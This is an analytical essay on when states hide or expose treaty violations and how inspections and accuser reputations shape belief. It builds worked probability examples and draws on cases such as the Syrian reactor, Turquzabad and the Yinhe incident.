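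Some governments keep quiet about a violation because they want the treaty to survive. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, model this choice with three states. The first may break the rules. The second, the enforcer, sees whether it has and decides whether to tell anyone. The third knows only what the enforcer reveals and must decide whether to break the rules too. The enforcer wants as many states as possible to comply, and it bears a small penalty for hiding a violation.

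If the enforcer exposes a violation publicly, the violator may back down to avoid punishment. If the violator persists, the exposure may persuade a third state to break the rules too, either because it now faces a known threat or because it concludes that violations are common and carry little stigma. The enforcer therefore hides a violation when it can't reverse it and the third state would comply as long as it remained unsure whether one had occurred. If all three knew one another's motives exactly, hiding would be pointless, because the third state would work out that a violation had occurred.

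Hiding violations that the enforcer can't reverse makes its silence less reassuring. Suppose 10% of states cheat and the enforcer detects them all but can reverse only half of the violations. If it published everything, silence would prove that a state had complied. If it hides the half it can't reverse, 50 of every 950 states it says nothing about are cheating, or about 5%. Other governments will tolerate that risk for some violations but not for others, so hiding violations can itself weaken a treaty.

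Carnegie and Carson apply the model to 13 secret nuclear programmes that American intelligence knew about. The United States concealed five: those of Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and Iraq before 1990. In each case it doubted that pressure would work and feared that other states would follow. Henry Kissinger said of Israel that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". The United States publicised the other eight. It expected pressure to work on North Korea, Taiwan, South Korea, Algeria, Libya and Iraq after 1990. It thought pressure on Brazil and Argentina would fail, but saw little risk that others would follow.

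All 13 cases match the prediction, but this is weaker support than it sounds because the researchers had to judge from documents how hopeful officials were and how much they feared imitation. They also counted private contacts with other governments and authorised leaks as publicity. The exposure of South Korea and Taiwan and the concealment of India's programme count against the simpler explanation that Washington protected its friends. But none of the five concealed programmes belonged to a main adversary of the United States, so the cases provide little evidence about whether a government would hide a violation by its chief rival, which it would normally be eager to expose.

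The two studies also explain some of the same silences differently. Carnegie and Carson introduce the problem of sensitive information with America's decision to withhold what it learned about Pakistan's weapons programme in 1978, while *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* attributes the concealment of Pakistan's programme to fear of imitation. Both motives may have played a part, but outsiders who see only the silence can't tell which one mattered. The difference is important because better protection for intelligence sources would remove only the concern about sensitive information.

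### The Syrian reactor

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in the desert of eastern Syria. Syria said it was an unused military building. Israel didn't officially acknowledge the attack until 2018. Syria was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had accepted IAEA inspections, but neither Israel nor the United States, which had seen Israel's intelligence months before, had told the agency about the site.

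That autumn, someone applying the unravelling argument would have concluded that Israel had no good evidence. In April 2008 American officials showed Congress and the press photographs from inside the building, which they said was a nearly finished nuclear reactor that North Korea had helped to build. They explained that they had waited because earlier publicity might have pushed Syria into retaliating. They also volunteered that they had found no plant for extracting plutonium from the reactor's fuel, and so had low confidence that the reactor was part of a weapons programme. Because this admission weakened their case, it made the rest of what they said easier to believe.

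Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, complained that nobody had given the agency the information in time. When inspectors visited in June 2008, Syria had already cleared away the ruins and put up a new building. The inspectors found particles of processed uranium, which Syria attributed to Israeli missiles. Syria refused to let them return. Olli Heinonen, the agency's chief inspector until the summer of 2010, urged it in *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria* (2010) to use its power to demand access when a state's information is inadequate. The agency was reluctant to do so. In May 2011 it concluded that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared.

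The running example illustrates how much less an inspection could reveal after the delay. After an honest accusation, the probability of a violation is 0.64. If inspectors would find a real violation 70% of the time, finding nothing lowers that probability to 0.35. If a clean-up has cut their chance of finding one to 20%, finding nothing lowers it only to 0.59. An innocent state that had merely tidied up a bombed site would have remained under almost as much suspicion as before the inspection.

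Israel still had a reason not to go to the IAEA first. The agency could have kept the photographs secret, but it would have had to ask Syria for access to the building, and Syria would have learned from the request that someone had found the reactor. It could then have refused entry or strengthened its air defences. Confidentiality protects the source of the evidence better than it hides the fact that somebody knows, and a government planning an attack may care more about hiding that it knows.

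### What authentication can settle

Photographs are weaker evidence when accusers might forge them, but checking that they are genuine can restore their value. In the table of photographs, a strong one raises the probability of a violation to 0.80. Suppose 5% of accusers without a strong photograph would fake one that looked just as good. For every 1,000 suspicions, the audience would then see 43 strong-looking photographs of real violations and about 54 of innocent sites, so the probability would fall to 0.44. A test that exposed every fake would bring it back to 0.80. To detect fakes, experts can compare a photograph with independent images of the same building, or check a digital signature that the camera added when it took the picture.

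The test can't raise the probability above 0.80, because the remaining doubt is about what the photograph shows. A genuine picture of a large building with heavy cooling may show a legal data centre. Authentication would have exposed the forged documents about Iraqi uranium purchases in Niger, but much of what Colin Powell showed the UN Security Council in 2003 was real material that American analysts had misread. Authentication also doesn't reveal what the accuser left out, so all three signs in the earlier example could pass every test and the probability of a violation could still be 0.02.

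Sometimes the body best able to authenticate a document has good reason not to. In 2012 the Associated Press published a document about Iran's nuclear work, and reported that officials from a country critical of the programme had leaked it. According to a Carnegie Endowment (2012) article, Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, was right to refuse to confirm or deny that the agency knew of the document. Confirming it would have revealed to Iran what evidence inspectors had, while the leakers would have learned from a denial what inspectors lacked. Other governments had to judge the document by its contents and the leakers' motives.

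## Why can a tip work where an assertion fails?

If the accuser names a place that inspectors can visit, other governments can wait for the inspectors' findings instead of weighing the accuser's motives. Acton notes that national intelligence agencies are better at picking up the first signs of secret activity, while international inspectorates can confirm or disprove an allegation on the spot, and governments see them as legitimate.

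### What inspectors add to the accuser's word

In the running example, an honest accusation raises the probability of a violation to 0.64, which is too low for governments that want to be 75% sure before they impose sanctions. They could send inspectors instead. Out of 1,000 suspicions, the accuser passes on 125 tips, and 80 of them are right. Inspectors find a violation at 56 of those 80 sites and at none of the 45 innocent ones. A visit prompted by an honest tip therefore finds a violation with probability 0.45, against 0.07 for a visit to a suspect site chosen without a tip. The governments can then sanction 56 violators without punishing anyone innocent.

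A tip requires only enough trust in the accuser to justify sending inspectors. If they report a violation, the probability that it occurred is 1 even if the accuser was biased or guessing, because inspectors in the example never report a violation that isn't there.

Requiring a find also reduces what an accuser can gain by bluffing. If governments imposed sanctions on an assertion alone, an accuser whose intelligence had flagged nothing would win them as easily as one with good grounds. If they wait for a find, a groundless tip rarely succeeds. The 875 sites that the accuser's intelligence has not flagged include only 20 real violations, and inspectors would find 14 of them, so a tip about one of these sites leads to sanctions 1.6% of the time. Even mild embarrassment over an empty inspection could outweigh that small chance. This protection fails if the accuser wants the visit itself, perhaps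 to spy on the facility, since an empty inspection then serves it almost as well as a find.

### How much bluffing inspectors can tolerate

Inspections use up staff time and intrude on the accused, so inspectors won't follow every tip. Suppose a visit costs 0.2 of the value of a find. Inspectors should then go only if the chance of a find is at least 0.2. Let $b$ be the probability that an accuser with no grounds alleges a violation anyway. It then adds $875b$ groundless tips to the 125 honest ones, and $20b$ of the extra tips happen to be right. Inspectors should act on tips as long as

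$$0.7\times\frac{80+20b}{125+875b}\;\ge\;0.2.$$

Multiplying out gives $56+14b\ge 25+175b$, so $b$ can be at most 31/161, or about 19%.

| Chance of a tip without grounds ($b$) | Tips per 1,000 suspicions | Finds if inspectors follow every tip | Chance of a find per visit | Probability of a violation after an empty visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 56 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 0.10 | 213 | 57 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
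| 0.19 | 291 | 59 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 0.50 | 563 | 63 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 70 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

This limit is stricter than the 47% that governments could tolerate when they were unsure only of the accuser's motive. That calculation compared the harm of inspecting an innocent site with the harm of leaving a violator alone. Here a visit costs the same whether the site is guilty or innocent, and inspectors miss three violations in ten.

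Bluffing can settle at exactly this limit. Suppose the accuser loses 1 point in worsened relations when it makes an accusation and gains 4 points from a visit, even when it has no grounds. If inspectors followed every tip, the accuser would always bluff, and the chance of a find would fall to 0.07. Inspectors would then stop visiting, and the accuser would stop bluffing. In equilibrium, inspectors follow one tip in four, and the accuser bluffs 19% of the time when it has no grounds. Inspectors then only break even, so they are no better off than they would be without the accuser's tips.

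Tips are useful only when a visit costs between 0.07 and 0.45 times the value of a find. If visits cost more, inspectors wouldn't act even on an honest tip, and if they cost less, inspectors would visit every suspect site without waiting for a tip.

### Why checking doesn't end lying

In *Cheap Talk and Lie Detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022), a sender who always wants the strongest response makes a claim about the facts. The receiver can pay to learn whether the claim is true, but learning that it is false doesn't reveal the truth.

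When their example is applied to treaties, violations range in seriousness from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Accusers that have seen a violation in the upper half of the scale say so, and those that have seen one below a quarter falsely claim the same. Those in between admit that the violation is moderate, and governments don't check them. If each equal increase in the response is worth the same to the accuser, governments check 40% of the "upper half" claims. They respond at 0.75 if the claim proves true, at 0.125 if it proves false and at 0.54 if they don't check. A liar therefore gets an average response of 0.375, the same as an accuser that admits to having seen a moderate violation. An accuser that has seen a violation of 0.4 has no reason to exaggerate, because governments that caught it would assume it had seen one below a quarter.

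Checking is worthwhile only if both liars and truth-tellers make the same claim. Its value is $w(1-w)d^2$, where $w$ is the share of liars among those making the claim and $d$ is the gap between the average true state when the claim is honest and when it is a lie. In the example, $w$ is a third and $d$ is 0.625, so checking is worth about 0.087, which equals its assumed cost. Sadakane and Tam prove that in the receiver's best equilibrium, the information from checking is always worth exactly its cost. The receiver still gains, because the threat of a check keeps moderate accusers honest.

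This deterrent depends on the checker learning less than a treaty inspector usually would. Sadakane and Tam also consider checks that reveal the exact truth, and find that the receiver then checks either every claim or none. A sender caught exaggerating by such a check gets the response that fits the true facts, so it loses nothing by exaggerating. In the example, learning the exact seriousness would be worth only 0.083 to governments, less than the cost of checking, so they would never check. Inspectors who visit a site normally see how bad the violation is, so an accuser that calls a minor breach a major one may risk little unless governments also respond to the exaggeration itself.

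*Cheap Talk with Costly Verification* (Shaver, 2025) changes one assumption, so that the sender no longer knows how costly checking is for the receiver. Senders above a threshold tell the truth, and those below it lie by copying their claims. Apart from one borderline case, liars make every claim that truth-tellers make, and the receiver sometimes checks each one.

Some lying must persist however low the cost of checking falls. If a particular claim were always true, the receiver would never check it, and liars would start making it. As the highest possible cost of checking approaches zero, the receiver checks almost every time, yet senders at the bottom of the scale still lie. As that cost grows without limit, checking stops and the model becomes ordinary cheap talk. Because the receiver checks only when its own cost is low, the information is worth more to it on average than checking costs,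 unlike in Sadakane and Tam's best equilibrium.

The two models treat vague claims differently. In Sadakane and Tam's model, moderate senders make a vague claim that nobody checks. In Shaver's model, a sender can always abandon the vague claim for a precise one, which the receiver believes because it is unexpected. Sadakane and Tam assume instead that the receiver would think the worst of an unexpected precise claim. Neither assumption is obviously right for governments, so the models give little guidance on how far to trust an unusually exact accusation from a rival.

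Shaver's result depends on the sender knowing the truth, but real intelligence services make mistakes. In the running example, honest accusers are wrong 45 times in 125, which is reason enough to inspect even if nobody bluffs. Shaver's argument still applies to an accuser whose tips have always led to finds, because inspectors may start to treat its accusations as proof, and a false one would then be most likely to succeed.

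Better detection can also encourage lying. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025), the sender commits in advance to how often it will lie, and it lies more as detection improves. Suppose governments start with a 0.10 probability that a state has cheated and impose sanctions at 0.75, and the accuser knows the truth. With no detection, it can accuse 3.7% of innocent states and still be believed. If governments catch half of its lies, it can accuse 7.4%, so just as many false accusations go undetected. With these numbers, governments gain nothing until they catch more than about 96% of lies. Full commitment is unrealistic because states don't publish their rates of lying, but Min and Ederer find that the same forces operate under partial commitment, when better detection can even hurt the receiver.

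These results assume that the two sides share no interests. *Lies and consequences* (2019) studies a sender whose interests partly match the receiver's, and a receiver who detects lies with a fixed probability and doesn't have to decide whether to check. Complete honesty is then possible even if that probability is small. Since the checks don't depend on suspicion, they can continue when nobody lies.

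### When inspectors can check only one claim

An accuser with a long list of allegations can influence which one gets checked. In *Checking Cheap Talk* (Ball and Gao, 2025), a seller always wants a buyer to buy, and the buyer can examine one feature of the product. The seller's words could not affect a yes-or-no decision without the examination. The examination lets the seller credibly say which features are best, because the buyer judges quality from the examination.

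The same reasoning applies to an accuser that wants sanctions and alleges three violations, each of which is real with probability 0.2, independently of the others. If governments check one at random, they confirm it 20% of the time and should then expect 1.4 of the three to be real. If the accuser names its strongest allegation and they check that, they confirm it 49% of the time but should then expect only 1.23 to be real, because confirming the accuser's best case is weaker evidence for the others. If it names its strongest two and governments check one of them at random, they confirm it 30% of the time and should then expect 1.38 to be real.

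How many allegations the accuser should name depends on how demanding its audience is. Suppose governments impose sanctions only if they expect more than 1.2 real violations. If the accuser named one allegation, governments would do better to check one it had left out, since confirming it would mean at least two were real. Naming two avoids this problem and leaves both the accuser and the governments better off than with no advice. Ball and Gao prove the general pattern for a seller advising a buyer. When the seller recommends more features, the buyer buys less often, but the arrangement works at higher prices.

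The accuser's bias does little harm here. The accuser wants the check to succeed, so it points governments towards the violations they are most likely to confirm.

### What an empty inspection proves

An inspection that finds nothing lowers the probability of a violation but doesn't clear the accused. After an honest tip, it lowers the probability only from 0.64 to 0.35, because inspectors missed a real violation at 24 of the 69 sites where they found nothing. The remaining 0.35 is still more than three times the original 0.10.

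A second visit would find something with probability 0.24, just enough to make it worthwhile. If it also found nothing, the probability of a violation would drop to 0.14, and a third visit would no longer be worthwhile. This assumes that the second team has a 70% chance of finding a real violation even if the first team missed it. If the first team missed it because the hidden rooms were well built, the second will probably miss it too, so finding nothing again should hardly change the probability of a violation.

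The probability after an empty inspection also depends on the accuser's honesty. If the accuser bluffs at the 19% limit, an empty inspection leaves the probability at 0.11, about where it began. So a government that trusts the accuser and one that doesn't can read the same inspection report and disagree about whether to look again. An empty inspection also doesn't show that the accuser lied, since more than half of the inspections prompted by honest tips find nothing.

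### North Korea, 1992

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its inspection agreement with the IAEA took effect only in April 1992. In May it declared that it had separated a small quantity of plutonium in 1990, as Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council. IAEA inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste from making it.

The samples contained differing amounts of americium-241, which builds up as plutonium decays. Separating plutonium from spent fuel leaves the americium behind, so the amount in a sample indicates how long ago the separation happened. According to IPPNW (2023), an international physicians' group that opposes nuclear weapons, the agency concluded that North Korea had separated plutonium at least three times, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. North Korea denied it. The agency also found that the declared plutonium and the declared waste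 didn't match, which suggested there was plutonium it hadn't seen.

According to IPPNW, two sites at Yongbyon were thought to hold undeclared waste, reportedly on the basis of American satellite photographs. Inspectors had visited both briefly in September 1992, but in February 1993 North Korea refused to let them inspect the sites.

The agency had found the mismatch at a declared laboratory, so it had grounds for suspicion that did not depend on Washington. This made the satellite photographs more persuasive than they would have been alone. But the tip could not secure access for inspectors, and they could not collect the samples that might have settled the matter.

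### Turquzabad, 2018–19

In the summer of 2018 Israel told the IAEA about a warehouse at Turquzabad, in Tehran. Shipping containers were still on the site at the time, but the agency didn't ask to visit, according to *Presence of Undeclared Natural Uranium at the Turquz Abad* by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that tracks nuclear programmes. When Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly revealed the warehouse that September, satellite images showed that the containers were gone. Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's director general, stressed in response the agency's independence and the need to review information from others rigorously. Inspectors went in on 22 February 2019. The institute says that in the meantime Iran had most likely spread earth and rubble where the containers had stood.

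Inspectors from the UN nuclear agency found particles of natural uranium at a location Iran had not declared, according to The Times of Israel's *UN nuclear agency urges Iran to explain uranium particles at undeclared site*. The agency described the particles as "of anthropogenic origin", meaning that people had processed the uranium. Israel wanted the Iran nuclear deal to fail, so its word alone would have persuaded few of the deal's supporters. The particles gave them a reason to doubt Iran that didn't depend on trusting Israel.

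But the particles supported a narrower claim than Israel's. FDD (2019), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, notes that the technique can detect less than a microgram of uranium but shows only what was at the exact spot inspectors sampled. The finding established that undeclared uranium had been at the site, but not how much or what it was for.

Later visits followed a similar pattern. The IAEA (2025) reports that it visited three of four undeclared locations in Iran in 2019 and 2020 and found processed uranium particles at each. It describes the fourth, Lavisan-Shian, as extensively sanitised. These finds don't show how often tips are right, because the agency chose locations it already had reason to suspect.

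### Delay, leaks and samples

Delay gives the accused time to clean up, as Syria did, so even an honest tip may no longer be worth following. In the running example, inspectors should not go once their chance of finding a real violation drops below about 31%.

Reviewing a tip takes time too. Suppose a review would eliminate half of the false tips, raising the probability that a tip is right from 0.64 to 0.78. If the wait lowered the inspectors' chance of finding a real violation from 70% to below about 57%, their visits would succeed less often than if they had gone at once. Amano had a good reason to want a review, since an agency that acted immediately on every Israeli tip would have seemed to be working for Israel. The better remedy is to do the slow part before anyone sends a tip, by agreeing on what one must contain.

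Some evidence survives long delays. Inspectors investigating the Syrian reactor found processed uranium in samples they took in 2024, 17 years after Israel bombed it, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025). An illegal data centre probably wouldn't leave such durable traces once its owner had removed the chips.

The accused may also learn of the tip before inspectors arrive, from a spy inside the inspectorate or from the request for access itself. Inspectors can hide which site they suspect by asking to visit decoy sites at the same time, but in the running example only one decoy is justified. A visit to an unflagged site has only a 1.6% chance of a find. With one decoy, the average chance of a find is 23% per visit, above the 20% needed to justify visiting. With two, it falls to 16%.

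Finally, others have to trust the samples. If contamination or tampering produced false finds at 5% of innocent sites, 96% of finds after honest tips would still be real. If the accuser bluffed at the 19% limit, the figure would be about 85%, so anyone who doubted the accuser would have reason to doubt the findings too. The risk would be greater if the accuser could get at the samples, because it could then fake the proof. Inspectors can reduce this risk by collecting the samples themselves, sealing them in front of the accused's officials, and sending portions to several laboratories that don't know where they came from. They need access to do this. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. May Lose Track of Korea Plutonium* (1994) reported that Blix told the UN in May 1994 that his inspectors in North Korea had been unable to take samples properly. His agency said that within days it might no longer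 be able to verify whether North Korea had diverted plutonium from a reactor.

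## What does a false alarm cost the accuser later?

The same states accuse each other repeatedly and their audiences remember, so an accusation and its outcome change what governments believe about the accuser as well as the accused. Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014) define reputation broadly, as any belief about a trait or behaviour. The relevant belief here is the probability that the accuser would allege a violation regardless of what it had seen. A false alarm harms the accuser later if it raises that probability enough for governments to treat the next accusation differently.

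### What an accusation reveals about the accuser

In the earlier case, governments see a 0.20 chance that the accuser is motivated, meaning that it alleges violations regardless of the evidence. Of 1,000 suspicions, a motivated accuser would then have 200 and make 200 accusations. A sincere accuser would have the other 800 and make 100 accusations. Hearing an accusation therefore raises the probability that the accuser is motivated from 0.20 to 200 in 300, or 0.67.

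Inspectors find a violation after 14 of the motivated accuser's 200 accusations and about 45 of the sincere accuser's 100. An empty inspection raises the probability that the accuser is acting in bad faith to 0.77, and a confirmed violation lowers it to 0.24. Even after a confirmed violation, governments suspect the accuser slightly more than if it had never made an accusation.

Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, proves a general version of this result. In his model, an adviser either shares the decision maker's aims or is biased toward one particular decision whatever the facts, and everyone knows which decision that is. Recommending it harms the adviser's reputation even when the advice turns out to be right, because a biased adviser recommends it more often.

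The result depends on what kind of bad faith governments fear. In one extreme case, a bad-faith accuser never stays silent, so a single silence would prove an accuser sincere. A bad-faith accuser might instead report every flag and bluff half the time when it has none. Or it might want governments to act wrongly, and so accuse sites it believes innocent and keep quiet about those it has flagged.

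| What governments learn | Bad faith means always accusing | Bad faith means bluffing half the time without a flag | Bad faith means misleading governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| The accuser alleges a violation | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Inspectors then find nothing | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Inspectors then find a violation | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| The accuser stays silent | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

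Being proved right greatly improves the accuser's reputation only in the last column. The first two columns fit a rival better, because a rival usually wants action against the accused whether or not the accused is guilty.

How often a state accuses can therefore reveal more about it than how one case ends. Suppose a state suspects a violation ten times and makes five accusations, of which inspectors confirm two. That 40% success rate is close to the 45% expected of an honest accuser, but an honest accuser would have made only one or two accusations. If the alternative is an accuser that bluffs half the time, the probability of bad faith rises to 0.79. A state that made one accusation in ten suspicions and was wrong would be suspected of almost no bad faith.

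This comparison requires knowing how often the state could have made an accusation but didn't, which outsiders seldom know. It also requires a reasonable estimate of how common violations are. For example, if half the suspicions about a habitual cheater were justified, an honest accuser would allege a violation more than four times in ten.

A false alarm makes the accuser's next accusation less credible. If governments think there is a 0.77 probability that the accuser would accuse whether or not a violation had occurred, they would put the probability of a new violation at only 0.12 after its next accusation, too low to justify an inspection. Honest accusers can lose credibility this way too, because 55% of the inspections they prompt find nothing.

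### Telling the truth in order to be believed later

A dishonest accuser that understands all this won't accuse every time. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models people deciding whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. A source becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and at some point a hostile source may benefit from using that credibility to deceive. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe the typical pattern: the source builds trust early and then exploits it, which destroys trust from then on.

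The running example illustrates this with a small case now and a large one later. A visit in the large case is worth twice as much to a motivated accuser as a visit in the small one, where the accuser's intelligence has flagged nothing.

1. If motivated accusers always bluffed in the small case, an empty inspection would ruin them, and governments would ignore them in the large one. They would do better to keep quiet.
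2. If they never bluffed in the small case, governments would treat an empty inspection as an honest mistake. Bluffing would cost nothing, so they would bluff.
3. In equilibrium they bluff about a fifth of the time. An empty inspection then raises the probability of bad faith from 0.20 to 0.47, the point at which governments are indifferent between listening to the accuser and ignoring it. They ignore it in the large case about half the time.
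4. In the large case there is no future left to protect, so a motivated accuser always alleges a violation.

Silence in the small case lowers the probability of bad faith only from 0.20 to 0.17, because motivated accusers are mostly silent too. If the two visits were worth the same, motivated accusers would stop holding back, since they would be giving up one visit to protect another of equal value. In a similar numerical example from Morris, a biased adviser sometimes tells the truth when the later decision matters ten times as much to it as the present one, but always lies when the two matter equally.

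*Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to sources whose private information is sometimes wrong, such as insiders and financial gurus who move prices with misleading announcements. Because honest sources make mistakes too, the public can't be sure that a wrong announcement was a lie, so an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without being fully found out. Intelligence about hidden facilities is at least as noisy, so one exposed falsehood probably wouldn't destroy a rival's credibility.

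### When honesty pays

An accuser without grounds stays honest if the immediate gain from a false charge is smaller than the discounted value of the credibility it would expect to lose:

$$G<p\,\delta\,W$$

Here $G$ is the gain from the false charge, $p$ is the probability that the charge destroys the accuser's credibility, and $W$ is the value of being believed from next year onwards. The discount factor $\delta$ is the weight the accuser puts on next year relative to this one.

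Suppose one suspicious site comes up each year, and an accusation backed by a real flag is worth 80 points if governments believe it. Flags occur in one year out of eight, so being believed is worth 10 points a year on average. With $\delta=0.9$, permanent credibility is worth $W=10/(1-0.9)=100$ points. A charge without a flag leads to an empty inspection 98.4% of the time. If governments could then recognise the lie and never believed the accuser again, it would lose about 89 points on average, so it would not lie for a smaller gain.

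In practice governments can't tell when an accuser is lying. If they permanently stop believing an accuser after any inspection that finds nothing, even an honest one has a 7% chance each year of losing its credibility by accident. This reduces $W$ to 62 points, so the rule deters only false charges worth less than about 55 points. It also discourages true charges, because an accuser with a real flag expects to lose about 31 points by speaking and will keep quiet about any violation that is worth less than that to expose.

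Ignoring the accuser for three years instead would silence fewer honest warnings, only those worth less than about 12 points. But it would deter only false charges worth less than about 21 points. Unless governments can tell lies from mistakes, a penalty that deters more false charges will also silence more honest warnings.

A cost of lying may also produce steady exaggeration instead of honesty. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2008), a sender bears a cost that grows with the size of its lie, yet almost every sender still overstates its case. The receiver expects this and discounts the claims accordingly. A sender that reported exactly what it knew would seem to know of something milder, so it exaggerates too. Senders can't exaggerate past the top of the scale, so those with serious and very serious cases make the same claims. In treaty disputes, concern for its reputation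 may therefore limit how much an accuser exaggerates, while leaving the gravest accusations hard to tell apart.

Anne Sartori's *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005) argues that a state caught bluffing has more trouble getting its threats believed in later disputes, which usually gives it a reason to be honest. Guisinger and Smith's *Honest Threats* (2002) asks whether this reputation belongs to the country or to its leader. If it belongs to the leader, citizens have a reason to remove one caught bluffing, because a successor can restore the country's credibility. The paper concludes that diplomacy works better when leaders are accountable at home.

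A leader who fears removal has more to lose from a false accusation, but one who is about to leave office anyway has no future credibility as leader to protect. The damage to the country's credibility can also outlast the leader who made the accusation. American officials still faced questions about the weapons that were never found in Iraq when they warned of a Russian invasion of Ukraine in 2022, three presidents later.

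### When a state with real grounds stays silent

A government may care so much about being believed that it stops reporting violations. The adviser in Morris's model wants good decisions and protects its reputation only so that its later advice will count. The same reasoning applies to accusations. Governments fear an accuser that always alleges violations, so a sincere state improves its reputation by staying silent, even when an accusation would have proved correct. If later cases matter enough to it, the state sometimes keeps quiet about a real warning sign. The accusations that governments do hear then come more often from motivated accusers, so governments trust them less, and making one does more harm to the accuser's reputation. The sincere state then loses even less by keeping quiet, because governments would hardly have reacted to its warning.

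Morris proves that when later decisions are important enough, an accuser's concern for its reputation leaves only "babbling", meaning messages that convey no information. The accuser can't show its honesty by holding back accusations, because accusers with ulterior motives also stop making accusations that nobody believes.

The result guarantees this collapse only when the present case matters little compared with later ones, so governments lose the least important warnings first. That is some comfort, though small violations are also the easiest to reverse. Remembering the past restrains biased advisers and helps to identify them, but it can also silence good ones. Any of these effects can outweigh the others, so Morris doesn't conclude that governments should forget the past.

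Two changes to the model restore some honesty. First, concern for its reputation can keep a sincere accuser truthful if it can prove afterwards what its intelligence had shown. It might do this with a confidential file that inspectors open after a visit that finds nothing. Second, governments can worry equally about states that always clear the accused, such as its close allies, so that staying silent no longer makes a state look good. Morris finds that a good adviser can always be truthful in this second case if the only possible messages are "guilty" and "nothing to report", but he warns that the result doesn't hold when more messages are possible.

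Inspections can discourage a state from accusing a rival, because they may show that the accusation was false. Camara's *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction* studies experts whose advice affects how much the public later learns about whether they were right. If a state says nothing about a real violation, nobody may ever discover that it missed one. Random inspections of sites that no state has complained about would reveal some of these missed violations.

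The risk of losing its reputation over a false accusation doesn't necessarily make a state admit uncertainty. Backus and Little (2018) find that checking experts' claims and damaging their reputation when they are wrong is never enough to make them say "I don't know". Finding out later whether the question was answerable at all can work. For a treaty, this would mean asking whether the accuser's satellites or agents could have distinguished a violation from legal activity, whatever the inspectors found.

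A state may also keep quiet for reasons unrelated to its reputation. In a model by Bils and colleagues, an adversary with a secret source withholds information so that its target will think it is uninformed and act more openly.

### Why rivals have little reputation to lose

These models work best when the same audience checks the same source often, but treaty disputes may be years apart. If a suspicious site came up every five years instead of every year, never listening to the accuser again after an empty inspection would deter only false charges worth less than about 13 points, down from 55.

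It can also be unclear whether an accusation was false. The accused may refuse to admit inspectors, and if inspectors find nothing, the accuser can always say they missed the violation. If nobody settles the matter, the two sides will disagree about the accuser's record.

Many governments will have made up their minds about the accuser long before the accusation, and a false alarm changes the response only of those in between. Suppose an ally puts the probability that the accuser always accuses at 0.01, and a government that distrusts the accuser puts it at 0.80. After an inspection that finds nothing, the ally's estimate rises to 0.12 and the sceptic's to 0.98. Neither changes its response, because the ally still takes the accuser seriously and the sceptic never did. Morris finds the same pattern in how advisers behave. A biased adviser holds back only when its reputation is middling, because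 one more report will hardly change a very good or very bad reputation.

Historical evidence on reputation mostly concerns whether states carry out their threats, not whether they tell the truth. *What American Credibility Myth?* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2016) argues that past conduct matters, and quotes Saddam Hussein on America's departure from Lebanon after the killing of marines there. But it reports Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain's finding that the success of American threats didn't depend on whether Washington had followed through on earlier ones. Observers can usually see whether a state carried out a threat but often can't see whether an accusation was true, so a reputation for honest accusations is probably harder to build and harder to lose.

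## What do the records of past accusers show?

The United States has accused several rivals before much the same audience, so its record gives some idea of how far the theory of reputation holds. In 1993 it said that a Chinese ship was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, but inspectors found none on board. In 2002 and 2003 it said that Iraq was hiding banned weapons, but American teams found no weapons stockpiles there after the 2003 invasion. In late 2021 it began warning that Russia might invade Ukraine, and Russia did so in February 2022.

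### The Yinhe, 1993

John Tkacik was a China specialist in the State Department's intelligence bureau when the United States picked up information about the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship whose last stop was Iran. He and his colleagues considered the information "solid gold", according to excerpts from his oral history in *Spy vs. Spy* (van Heijst, 2018). It went into the president's daily briefing, and Anthony Lake, the national security adviser, insisted on acting.

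American officials worried that China would get rid of the evidence if they mentioned the *Yinhe*, so they first asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether Chinese law allowed anyone to export the chemical concerned. They learned that it did not. They raised the ship only after it had left Chinese ports, and China replied that it carried no such chemicals.

*Saudis May Inspect Chinese Cargo Due in Iran* (Los Angeles Times, 1993) reports that the alleged cargo was thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas, and thionyl chloride, an ingredient of nerve gas. Washington never published its evidence or identified its sources, but others could check the accusation because it named a ship. Customs officers in Singapore found the suspect container on the ship's manifest but could not open its doors because the containers were packed too tightly. In Jakarta, American military attachés watched the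 ship for the 12 hours it spent in port.

China then made the dispute public and accused the United States of bullying. The two governments agreed that Saudi officials would lead an inspection in the port of Dammam, with American and Chinese delegations present. Tkacik recalled that the Americans went straight to the container they suspected and found "toys, ballpoint pens, and a lot of anodyne stuff". Inspectors checked the ship's 600 containers and found neither chemical, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*.

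Searching a ship is more conclusive than searching a country. If opening every container would reveal the chemicals 95% of the time, finding nothing would lower the probability that an honest accusation was correct from 0.64 to 0.08, rather than to 0.35 as in the running example. But the search at Dammam showed only what was aboard when the ship was searched. Some American officials told the Los Angeles Times privately that the chemicals had been on the ship when it left China, and that someone had since unloaded or dumped them.

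Hua Di, a former engineer in China's missile programme, gave Stanford News Service a different explanation. Sources in China had told him that the chemicals were on the original loading list, but that Chinese customs blocked the export because Beijing had intercepted an American agent's report. If this second-hand account is right, the agent had reported a real plan.

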